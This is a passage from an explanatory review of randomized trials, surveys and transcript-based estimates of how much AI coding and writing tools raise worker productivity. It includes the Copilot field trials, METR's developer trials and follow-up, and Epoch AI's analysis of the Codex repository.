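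When Cui and colleagues calculated the effect of using Copilot, they also gave more weight to weeks in which take-up differed most between the two groups, such as March 2023 at Microsoft. This makes good use of limited data if Copilot's effect was the same throughout. If the tool was improving, or people who signed up later gained more, the weighting also changes what the estimate describes. Without it, the combined gain is 19%, with an interval from −11% to 48%, so the statistical significance of the headline figure depends on the weighting. The method is sensible, but the companies' trials were not preregistered, so the researchers had not publicly committed to it before the data came in.

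Being offered Copilot had a much smaller effect than using it. In the weeks before the control groups got Copilot, developers at Microsoft and Accenture who were invited to use it completed 4.7% more pull requests than those who were not, with an interval from about −2% to 12%. The corresponding effect of use was 20%. At Microsoft, the ratio of the access effect to the use effect implies that average take-up in the two groups differed by only about 18 percentage points over those weeks. A manager in early 2023 who expected 26% more output from a whole department would have been disappointed. Cui and colleagues point out that take-up has risen quickly since then, which makes the 26% figure a better guide for later years.

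Accenture's results for other measures are less encouraging. Developers compiled their code 92% more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%, which might mean they were accepting suggestions and then compiling to check whether they worked. Microsoft's data show no such fall, and reviewers there approved a somewhat higher share of pull requests. The assumption behind the estimated effect of using Copilot is also weaker at Accenture, because encouragement from a manager could make people work harder whether or not they use it.

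Accenture had started an earlier trial in April 2023, but abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42% of the developers taking part. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect on pull requests was −39%, with a margin of error of about 72 points either way. Microsoft hadn't logged who in the control group was using Copilot, so Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main estimate but reported it. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%. Readers would probably never have heard of this trial if the other three hadn't led to a paper, and we don't know how many other companies have dropped trials without reporting them.

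The gap between the 26% and Peng's result is wider than the published figures suggest, because cutting the time for a task by 55.8% is equivalent to a 126% gain in output. The two results are still compatible, since a set task is all coding, while a developer's week also includes meetings, reviews and working out what to build. If Copilot cut the time for a little over a third of a developer's work by 55.8% and did nothing for the rest, the whole week's work would take about 79% as long, and the developer could do 26% more.

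Newer and more junior staff seem to have gained most. At Microsoft, developers who had joined more recently increased their output by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, and longer-serving ones by 8% to 13%. Most of the differences are too noisy to be statistically significant, but they agree with Noy and Zhang's finding and with a study of call-centre staff that used a staggered rollout instead of random assignment.

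### Work beyond people's training

More recent trials test whether AI lets people do work they otherwise couldn't. Brosch, Langer and colleagues, in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. A randomly chosen group got ChatGPT Pro accounts, and the rest had no internet access. Everyone did one task from the apprenticeship curriculum and two deliberately beyond it, of the kind a junior software or network engineer would do.

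On the two harder tasks, apprentices with AI scored 26 to 31 percentage points more of the available marks. Across all three tasks, the gains ranged from 26 to 44 points, which roughly doubled performance. Some of the gain came from apprentices attempting questions they would otherwise have left blank. Because Germany has a standard curriculum, the trial could clearly separate what the apprentices had been taught from what they hadn't, which is rare in this kind of research.

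The gain is probably larger than it would be in a workplace because the control group had no internet access. Brosch and colleagues chose this condition to match the apprentices' exams, but a junior technician without AI could still use a search engine or ask a colleague.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants, most of whom couldn't code, data science problems that GPT-4 could not solve by itself. One group got ChatGPT and a 20-minute training session, and the other got an equally long session on Stack Overflow and similar public resources. On a scale set by professional data scientists, the ChatGPT group scored 49 points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. The ChatGPT group as a whole still did worse than the data scientists, but its members with some coding experience matched them on coding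 and statistics.

Afterwards the consultants answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it did no better. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while someone wears it. A few hours' practice is probably too little to teach consultants data science, so the trial can't settle whether months of such work would teach them anything. Attrition is a bigger worry. The trial involved 986 consultants, the paper's abstract gives a sample of 573, and 487 submitted any work. If struggling consultants gave up at different rates in the two groups, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

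The apprentices, by contrast, understood their tasks at least as well with AI as without it. But they were tested straight after each task on the material they had just worked on, which is much easier than solving new problems unaided. Brosch and colleagues also cite a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in which AI helped junior lawyers most while they had it, but only senior lawyers performed better without it afterwards. A gain measured during a trial may therefore last only as long as the firm keeps paying for the AI.

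### When colleagues share the work

The arithmetic so far treats each worker as a separate observation, which doesn't work when people produce something together. Suppose two colleagues write a proposal and their firm randomly gives one of them an AI tool. They hand in the same proposal, so a comparison between them shows no effect, even if the tool made the proposal twice as good.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by randomizing whole pairs. In one-day workshops at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in 2024, 791 staff developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one person from research and one from the commercial side. Within each arrangement, some had a tool built on GPT-4 and others had no AI tool.

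| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 154 people | 155 people |
| Working in pairs | 230 people (115 pairs) | 252 people (126 pairs) |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues counted each pair's single solution as one observation, so the trial has 550 observations instead of 791. Counting the 482 people in pairs separately would have made the confidence intervals for pairs about 30% too narrow. The researchers also told participants only that each would have a personalized version of the workshop, so that nobody without AI would feel shortchanged, which few other trials have managed.

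People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those from pairs without it. Most of the benefit came from better initial ideas, and choosing between the ideas still depended on human judgment. This does not show that a firm could replace one person in every pair, because the experiment paired people at random for a single day of generating ideas and did not measure what a colleague contributes over a year of developing a product.

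In most workplaces, people work neither completely independently nor on one shared document. Microsoft randomized 616 developers individually and the other 1,130 in teams averaging about six. Where it randomized individuals, developers who submitted more pull requests with Copilot may have given colleagues in the control group more code to review, slowing them down and making Copilot look better than it was. Randomizing teams reduces that problem.

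Randomizing individuals can also miss benefits that appear only when everyone has the tool. Dillon and colleagues found changes mainly in things workers can alter alone, such as time spent on email, and not in things that require coordination. People may not be able to shorten a meeting when half the attendees don't have AI. A trial that gave AI to whole departments might show larger benefits, or it might show that coordinated work is slow to change.

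### Short tasks, old tools and volunteers

In a set task, the researcher decides what people work on, so the result is an old-task uplift for one task. It leaves out what people choose to do with the time they save, which is the choice that matters most over a longer period, and anything that happens after the task ends, such as a colleague fixing the code a month later. Even in the longest of these trials, the control group got the tool in less than a year. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) notes that this research follows tasks over weeks or months and never follows careers.

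Longer exposure could raise the effect, as people learn how to use the tool, or lower it, as they lose skills. When Cui and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting Copilot with that of developers who hadn't yet adopted it, the gain in pull requests grew from 2% in the first three months to 11% later. But the estimates based only on the random invitations were about 32% in both periods, with margins of error too wide to tell whether the effect changed.

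The age of the tools is a more obvious problem. Peng's programmers had a 2022 autocomplete tool, Noy and Zhang's writers had GPT-3.5, and the consultants had GPT-4 from 2023. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes all the earlier studies it reviews as tests of completion or chat tools. Agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole change to a program, are a different kind of deployment. The old percentages can't be scaled up by how much models have improved, because the way people work with the tools has changed too. A current model may easily solve the business case that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023, but its users may make the same kind of mistake on a harder one.

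Volunteers differ from other workers in ways that can raise or lower the measured effect of AI. The Upwork advertisement mentioned Copilot by name and said that people would do the task "with or without the AI help", so it may have attracted programmers who were curious about the tool. Those who didn't get Copilot also knew that others had it. The Procter & Gamble staff enrolled through a company programme for learning about generative AI. The three companies in Cui's analysis offered Copilot to staff without asking for volunteers, and 30% to 40% of developers never tried it.

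Withholding AI from a control group for months has also become harder. Microsoft had to end its trial early in 2023 because people without Copilot wanted it, and many workers would now turn down a job that didn't allow them to use AI. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by randomizing tasks instead of people, as METR has done, so that each developer uses AI on some tasks and not on others.

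## Trials that allow AI on some tasks and not others

Researchers can randomize tasks instead of people. Each participant lists tasks they need to do anyway. The researchers randomly allow or forbid AI on each task and compare how long the two groups of tasks took.

This design suits small groups because each person works both with and without AI. When the insurer split its ten clerks into two groups of five, most of the noise came from differences in the clerks' speed, and the interval extended nearly six reports either side of the estimate. If the insurer randomized claims instead, it could compare each clerk's work with AI to the same clerk's work without it. In the ideal case, where each clerk's two sets of claims are equally hard, the insurer would see all ten individual gains, from Dev's −1 to Ines's +5. Those gains average two, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 3.2.

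Real claims vary in difficulty, so some noise remains. Researchers can reduce it by giving each person more tasks and asking beforehand how long each task should take.

### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which ran from February to June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their own project for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

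Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, ideally of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then marked each task as AI-allowed or AI-disallowed. Because developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, they could not appear more productive by splitting one change into several. On AI-allowed tasks they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On AI-disallowed tasks they could use a search engine but no generative AI. They logged their own working time, including time spent on fixes that a reviewer asked for.

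The developers finished 136 AI-allowed tasks and 110 AI-disallowed ones. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

change in time = e^β − 1

Adjusting for the forecast of how long each task would take without AI helps separate slow work from big tasks. On AI-disallowed tasks, the forecast had a correlation of 0.59 with the time actually taken. If the correlation is similar on the log scale, including the forecast removes about a third of the variance, which is equivalent to having about 50% more tasks. The adjustment also corrects for chance differences between the two groups. Random assignment had put slightly longer tasks in the AI-allowed group, where the average forecast was 116 minutes, compared with 106 minutes in the AI-disallowed group. AI-allowed tasks took 34%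 longer in the raw averages and 19% longer after the correction.

| | Change in task time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

With AI allowed, a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119, an uplift of −16%. Afterward, the developers believed the uplift had been 25%. The measured figure is the effect of access to AI, which developers could choose not to use. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers used no AI on 16% of the AI-allowed tasks and used it on three of the 54 AI-disallowed ones.

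The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, and AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of a third or more. So they had some sense of where AI helped more, but were wrong about whether it helped overall. They may have misjudged this because the work felt easier. Some developers reported less effort with AI, although others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Someone might sensibly accept a slower method because it is less tiring, but might also mistake the ease for speed. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, found the result quite plausible for the models and tasks concerned, and said they were now less confident when work with AI feels fast.

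### Why might AI have slowed them down?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear or no evidence for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test subgroups properly, so most of what follows is suggestive.

The explanation that best fits other research is that these developers knew their code too well to need help. AI slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they had done often and on tasks they could do from memory. This would also explain the contrast with the Copilot trials, where newer staff gained most. But the researchers collected the ratings behind these findings only for the later half of the tasks, and the evidence is moderate at best.

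The size and age of the projects may also have affected the result. Developers complained that the AI made stray edits in large files and didn't know unwritten rules, such as which odd-looking lines had to stay for backward compatibility. But the trial included only large projects, so it offers no comparison with small ones. The evidence for this explanation is the developers' remarks and the larger gains in studies that used small, new tasks, such as the web server that Peng and colleagues asked developers to write.

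Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing it by hand. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting for it took about 4%. Unreliable output alone can't explain a lasting slowdown, because the developers were free to stop using the tool. They must also have overrated it, which is why Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as a separate cause.

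Critics focused most on the developers' inexperience with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. *On METR's AI Coding RCT* calls this by far the strongest counterargument to the study. The trial gives the argument limited support. Developers who had already used Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and excluding each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks hardly changed the result. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was roughly 25% faster with AI. But a second developer later told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the estimated speedup for the experienced group to about zero. People new to a tool can also benefit from it. Noy and Zhang's writers signed up for ChatGPT in the middle of their experiment and still finished much sooner.

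But learning may take weeks of ordinary work. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) had four engineers who program industrial robots work with and without a coding agent on two days eight weeks apart. The agent made them faster only at highly repetitive code, but their results with it were better on the second day, especially at following the company's programming standards. Fares and Herbold had also reconfigured the agent in between, so the improvement isn't all learning, and four people are too few for a general estimate.

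Others suspect that hourly pay caused the slowdown, because it gave developers no financial reason to finish sooner. But they were paid hourly both with and without AI, so this explains the slowdown only if they dawdled more when they had AI. The researchers decided against a bonus per task because it would have tempted developers to split tasks or cut corners. Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it, but that difference could easily be chance, and developers who said their tasks had grown saw less slowdown than the rest.

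The main statistical objection came from the computer scientist Ben Recht in *Are Developers Finally Out of a Job?* (2025). The developers chose the order of their tasks after the tasks were randomly assigned, and one task can change how long another takes. Someone using a new tool for the ninth time is quicker than on the first, and someone on a fourth task in a row may be tired. The regression assumes that this kind of interference doesn't happen. Recht would accept the averages and standard deviations for the two groups of tasks, but not the error bars.

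His objection weakens the interval more than the average. Letting developers choose the order of their tasks biases the average only if they scheduled the two kinds differently, for example by saving the AI-disallowed ones for when they were fresh. No developer reported doing this, though Becker and colleagues couldn't see their full schedules. The interval is less secure because its lower end is only 2%, and a method that accounts for chance in which 16 developers were picked already gives a somewhat wider one. The trial is therefore strong evidence that these developers did not get the 20% time saving they believed they had, but weaker evidence that AI slowed them down.

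Becker and colleagues also worried that developers who depend on AI might have refused to join a study that took it away for half their tasks. Nobody gave that reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that this restriction would probably keep him out of future rounds.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and younger projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code.

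| Group | Change in task time when AI is allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for returning developers went from a 19% loss to an 18% saving in less than a year, but both follow-up intervals include zero, and the one for returning developers overlaps with the original. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. It has several reasons for distrusting the figures.

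More developers refused to take part, and a growing share told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when paid to work on tasks of their own choosing. One who did take part compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Those who refuse probably expect the most from AI, and if their expectations are even roughly right, their absence makes the measured time saving too small.

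Among those who did join, 30% to 50% held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured saving too small, and the error can be very large.

### How ten tasks become seven

Take an invented developer with ten tasks to do, and suppose we could see how many hours each would take both ways.

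| Task | Without AI | With AI | Submitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash in code she wrote | 2 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Reword an error message | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Reorganise a central module | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Add a small option | 2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Find out why a test is slow | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Update an outside library | 2 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Write missing documentation | 2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Write tests for an old module | 6 | 2 | No |
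| Build a settings page in an unfamiliar language | 8 | 2 | No |
| Convert the project to a new interface | 12 | 4 | No |
| **All ten tasks** | **40** | **21.4** | |
| **The seven she submits** | **14** | **13.4** | |

AI would cut the time for her ten tasks from 40 hours to 21.4, a saving of 46%. On the seven she submits, it would save 0.6 hours out of 14, or 4%. METR's regression weights every task equally regardless of length, which gives savings of about 32% on all ten tasks and 5% on the seven. By either measure, leaving out the other three tasks shrinks a large saving to one that a trial of this size could hardly distinguish from zero.

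The coin flips don't prevent this, because they randomize only the seven submitted tasks. The 4% estimate is correct for those tasks, and including more developers who behave like her would only make it more precise.

Her choice is also sensible. If she submits the last three tasks, the draw will on average remove half of the time AI could save her on them, adding nine hours of work. The trial would pay her $1,350 for those hours at $150 an hour, but $450 at $50 an hour. METR cut its rate from $150 to $50 between the two trials, and it thinks the cut probably contributed to the selection. The lower rate most likely shrank the measured saving by driving away the people and tasks that AI helps most, but it could also have increased it by putting off highly paid experts who gain little from AI. Either way, the change from +19% to −18% reflects both better tools and lower pay for participants.

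### Tasks and hours that go missing after the draw

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. A task that is never submitted is missing from both sides of the comparison, but one abandoned after the coin flip is missing from only one side. Suppose the developer in the example does submit the conversion job. If she is allowed AI, the data include a four-hour task, but if she isn't and gives up, a 12-hour task is missing. The remaining AI-disallowed tasks are then easier than the AI-allowed ones, which makes working without AI look faster than it is and understates the time AI saves. The regression can correct for tasks she expected to be long, but not for those she gave up because they were harder than she expected. In the first trial, developers left similar numbers of tasks unfinished on each side, seven with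 AI disallowed and six with AI allowed.

Logged times become less reliable when developers run agents in parallel. Under the instructions printed by Becker and colleagues, developers in the first trial were to log only active time, which is easy enough when they work on one task at a time. A developer who gives an agent a job, works on something unrelated for 40 minutes and then checks the result has to decide how many of those minutes to log. Counting all 40 makes AI look slow, but counting none can make it look too fast, because switching between tasks takes extra time that is logged to the other task. If that other task is AI-disallowed, the error favours AI twice, by understating the time for the AI-allowed task and overstating the time for the AI-disallowed one. The error could bias the result either way, and it affects only the developers who run several agents at once, who may well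 be the ones gaining most.

Developers also told METR that with AI they might write more tests or documentation, or produce code of a different quality. Time saved understates the benefit if the AI-assisted work was better and overstates it if the work was worse. Some also said they now attempted different kinds of task, so time saved on the listed tasks may not match the gain in value, for the reasons given earlier.

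METR considers its estimates likely lower bounds on the true effect for these developers, because the most important sources of bias, the missing people and missing tasks, both lower the estimates. That judgment about bias seems right, but the true effect could still be below 4%, since chance alone could have produced that figure even if AI had no effect on the submitted tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data to explore how much larger the true effect might be. Across the whole sample, AI-allowed tasks took 6% less time. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast saving at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of what the trial did observe, which gave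 a saving of about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards large savings, but it isn't an upper limit, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the data. In the example above, the three withheld tasks each save at least two-thirds, but none of the seven submitted tasks saves more than 20%, so no analysis of the submitted tasks could reveal the larger savings.

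### What could replace the design

One of the six alternatives METR lists is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people agree to the terms and stick to them. This would help for a while, but the more time AI saves people, the more METR would have to pay them to work without it.

Another option is to give everyone fixed tasks. Participants then can't withhold tasks, but they also lack the years of familiarity with the work that made the first trial informative. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial of this kind, run after METR's follow-up. Five people made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 published papers, one result per paper, by running the original code. Half the attempts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. The researchers set the order of tasks at random in advance,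 which addresses much of Recht's complaint. The attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long, so the agent cut the time by about 53%. The true saving is probably larger, because five of the 25 attempts without AI hit a three-hour limit and none of those with AI did.

The result is much larger than METR's, but getting a stranger's code to run is very different from improving a project one has maintained for five years. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did essentially all the work. The five participants were among the paper's authors, and the trial didn't include a check of whether the reproduced results were correct. It shows that a large gain is easy to detect, even with five people, when participants accept the tasks they are given. METR does not seem to have published a newer randomized estimate.

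METR could also go back to randomizing developers, with each person using AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people withholding individual tasks. But half the participants would have to give up AI completely, which is harder to agree to than giving it up for half their tasks, and the trial would lose the precision that comes from comparing people with themselves.

The other three alternatives have no randomized control group. Tests of what agents can finish alone leave out the time people spend instructing them and checking their work. Records of what developers do, such as the roughly 4% of code changes on GitHub that METR attributes to Claude Code, show how much people use AI but not how long the work would have taken without it. METR also hopes that carefully worded questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time, could give useful signals, but the questionnaires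 would rely on the same judgment that its first 16 developers got wrong by about 39 percentage points.

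## Estimates from surveys and work logs

In 2026 METR tried two of its possible replacements for the trial, a questionnaire and an analysis of work logs. Neither requires anyone to give up AI, so both can include people who would refuse to join a trial. But both rely on an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI, because nobody observes that. In a survey the worker makes the estimate, and in the log-based methods a language model makes it after reading a record of the work.

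A trial of the insurer's drafting tool uses other clerks' reports to estimate how many reports the clerks with the tool would have written without it in March. With surveys and work logs, Ana or a model estimates this number for her from the 22 reports she wrote with the tool. If most people's estimates err in the same direction, surveying more people doesn't remove the error.

### Asking workers

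Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One question was about speed, meaning how much longer their current tasks would have taken without AI. Three were about value:

- How many months would it have taken you without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
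- How many copies of you without AI would your team need to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The median respondent said AI made people three times as fast. The median estimate of the gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

Speed and value differ mainly because of task substitution. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, the researcher does 36 hours of ordinary work and uses the other four to do what would have taken 120. That makes 156 hours' work, or a speedup of 3.9 times, but the website may add very little to the week's value. A question about speed can also understate value, for example when AI makes a more important project possible.

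METR expected a wider gap between the speed and value estimates than it found. It also thinks people often answer in terms of speed no matter what they are asked, and if some respondents did so here, the value figures are too high as well.

METR found the answers broadly consistent, with moderate correlations between the three value questions. But someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half the value without it, and answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR dropped ten respondents whose answers had many anomalies, and only about a third of all respondents had none. Consistent answers suggest that people hold a stable belief about AI, but that belief could still be wrong.

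METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group to the value questions. They know about the 2025 trial in which developers misjudged AI's effect, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both were overstating. It had doubts about two more, and thought a fifth was producing much more work but not ten times the value. It couldn't tell for the other two.

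Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who reply to a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it. Estimates from an ordinary workforce can be far lower. At BNY Mellon, where Chen and colleagues surveyed 2,898 engineers about Copilot, most reported saving less than an hour a week, an uplift of under 3% on a 40-hour week. But Copilot is a different tool from the agents that many of METR's respondents use, so the difference in results doesn't show which group's estimates were more accurate.

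### Do people's answers track real changes?

METR's survey respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. They gave all three figures in one sitting, so the rise partly reflects how they remember 2025. METR notes that the 1.3 figure fits the speed-up developers forecast in its first trial. But those developers were slower with AI, so the survey figure matches what they expected rather than what the trial measured.

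InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in an annual survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools almost certainly didn't get that much worse. Different people may have answered, or developers may have begun comparing their week with last year's, when they already had AI, instead of with a week without it.

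Surveys usually give larger gains than experiments. *Vibe Coding* found a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the highest claims about AI-assisted programming, made by users and vendors, and the lowest independently measured effects, but these figures cover different people, tools and years. METR knows of only one study that ran a survey and a field experiment on the same people with the same measure. In that trial, by Becker and colleagues, developers overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points. People can also underestimate their gains on a set task, as participants did in the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues, which *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) points out. There is therefore no standard correction for survey answers.

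METR also asked what people would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because some people offered more than their entire estimated salary, and because employees have little reason to pay for a gain that goes mostly to their employer. It suggests that a future survey could take AI away from some respondents for a month, so that people would have a reason to answer carefully. It also recommends asking managers how much more valuable their staff's work has become.

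### METR's transcript method

Work logs remove some of the reliance on memory. Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of METR's technical staff worked with Claude Code. Deng calculated a "time savings factor" for each person on each day:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

Anthropic used the same ratio in its study of Claude conversations, but there Claude estimated both numbers from the chat. That is how Anthropic arrived at cases such as curriculum development, where users appeared to finish in 11 minutes what would have taken 4.5 hours. Deng took the time spent with AI from the logs, and only the time without AI came from a model. The method has four steps:

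1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarises what the agent did after each message from the user, leaving the code changes intact.
2. GPT-5, a later model, reads this shortened transcript and decides which requests succeeded. It then estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. Failed and abandoned requests count as zero, as does time spent setting up agents or fixing trivial bugs that the agent introduced.
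3. A program divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counts once, however many agents the person was talking to.
4. Deng divides the day's total from step 2 by the total from step 3.

Suppose an engineer types messages at 9:02, 9:07, 9:15 and 9:41. They fall in three ten-minute windows, so the method counts 30 minutes of work. If GPT-5 estimates that the work would have taken two hours by hand, the speedup is a factor of four. But if she also spent 9:20 to 9:40 reading the agent's code, she actually worked for 50 minutes and the factor is 2.4. The method can also overstate her time, since a single message that takes five seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

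| Staff member | Main agents running at once, on average | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Allowing for day-to-day variation, the factors range from about 1.5 to 13. Taken literally, A's figures imply that A's output on a typical day would take an experienced engineer about 130 hours. A often has ten or more sessions open and writes detailed plans so that agents can run unattended for an hour or more.

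Among the seven people, those who ran more agents at once tended to have a higher factor. Deng doesn't claim that one caused the other, and the additional tasks may be worth less. Still, the pattern suggests that METR's first trial, in which developers did one task at a time, could understate the gain for people who work like A.

### The check against 34 human estimates

Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by people. Four staff members judged 26 of their own transcripts, and one judged eight more from the resulting pull requests and issue descriptions alone. GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the human ones, though some were further off. The correlation was 0.83 on a log scale, higher than the 0.67 between developers' estimates and recorded times in Anthropic's data.

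Those two correlations measure different things. One compares estimates by Anthropic's developers with recorded times, and the other compares GPT-5's estimates with people's guesses about work that nobody did by hand. A correlation also doesn't reveal a consistent error of scale. If GPT-5 had doubled every estimate, the correlation would still be 0.83 and every time savings factor would be twice as large.

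GPT-5's estimate was the longer one in most of the 34 cases. Deng also asked several staff members, at the end of a working day or the next morning, how many times faster Claude Code had made them. Every answer was below the factor calculated from the transcripts. If people tend to overrate AI's help, as METR's first trial suggests, the transcript figures may overstate the speedup by more than this comparison shows.

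Models have also overestimated how long people take in other tests. In *BRIDGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated human times for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They ranked the exercises roughly correctly but consistently put the times too high. Part of the excess may arise because the recorded times are those of the first people to solve each exercise, who are presumably faster than a typical expert. On a set of software fixes, the models' estimates were too close together to distinguish longer jobs from shorter ones.

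*BRIDGE* proposes using which AI models succeed or fail at a task to estimate how long the task would take a human. On Cybench, 92% of its estimates were within a factor of two. But the method requires many models to attempt every task, which is impractical for a month of someone's ordinary work.

### Why the factor is a "soft upper bound"

Deng regards the factor as a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the seven people became, and expects the true gain to be substantially lower. One reason is that they did some tasks only because AI made them quick, which METR calls Cadillac tasks. One staff member judged eight pull requests and wouldn't have done about three and a half of them without AI. These accounted for 47% of the estimated time. If the extra work was worth nothing, a factor of four would fall to about 2.1. It was probably worth something, so the right figure for that case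 lies between 2.1 and four.

The most extreme transcript had a factor of 196. The user sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, which GPT-5 estimated would have taken 785 minutes by hand. Someone without AI might well have tried only three or four of the tools. A's result doesn't depend on a few such cases, since A's average and median factors per transcript were fairly close.

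Errors in judging the transcripts also push the factor up. GPT-5 tended to count a request as successful if the user left without complaining. It read each transcript separately, so when someone gave up and started again in a new session, it could credit the same work twice. METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in, so they would have finished it sooner than the generic experienced engineer described in the instructions.

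The transcripts also cover only part of the day. If a researcher codes for four hours at a factor of four and then spends four hours in meetings, the whole day's uplift is 2.5 times:

(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 2.5

The bound may not hold because AI may also help with work outside Claude Code. If the researcher spent two of those meeting hours using a chatbot on other work with a factor of ten, the day's uplift would be 4.75, higher than the coding factor. Deng thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

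### Epoch AI's estimate for Codex

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, adapted Deng's method to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had no transcripts, so it used the 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each read the description, the commit messages and a sample of the code changes, then estimated how many hours one experienced engineer would need to produce the same change without AI. Epoch took the median of the three estimates.

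Epoch couldn't see how long the engineers actually worked, so it didn't calculate a ratio. Instead, it added up the estimated hours of work for each person on each calendar day and counted the days when the total exceeded 24 hours, which is more than anyone could do unaided. The table covers the 41 core contributors, and a contributor-day is one person's work on one day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 estimated hours | Days with at least 24 estimated hours |
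|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
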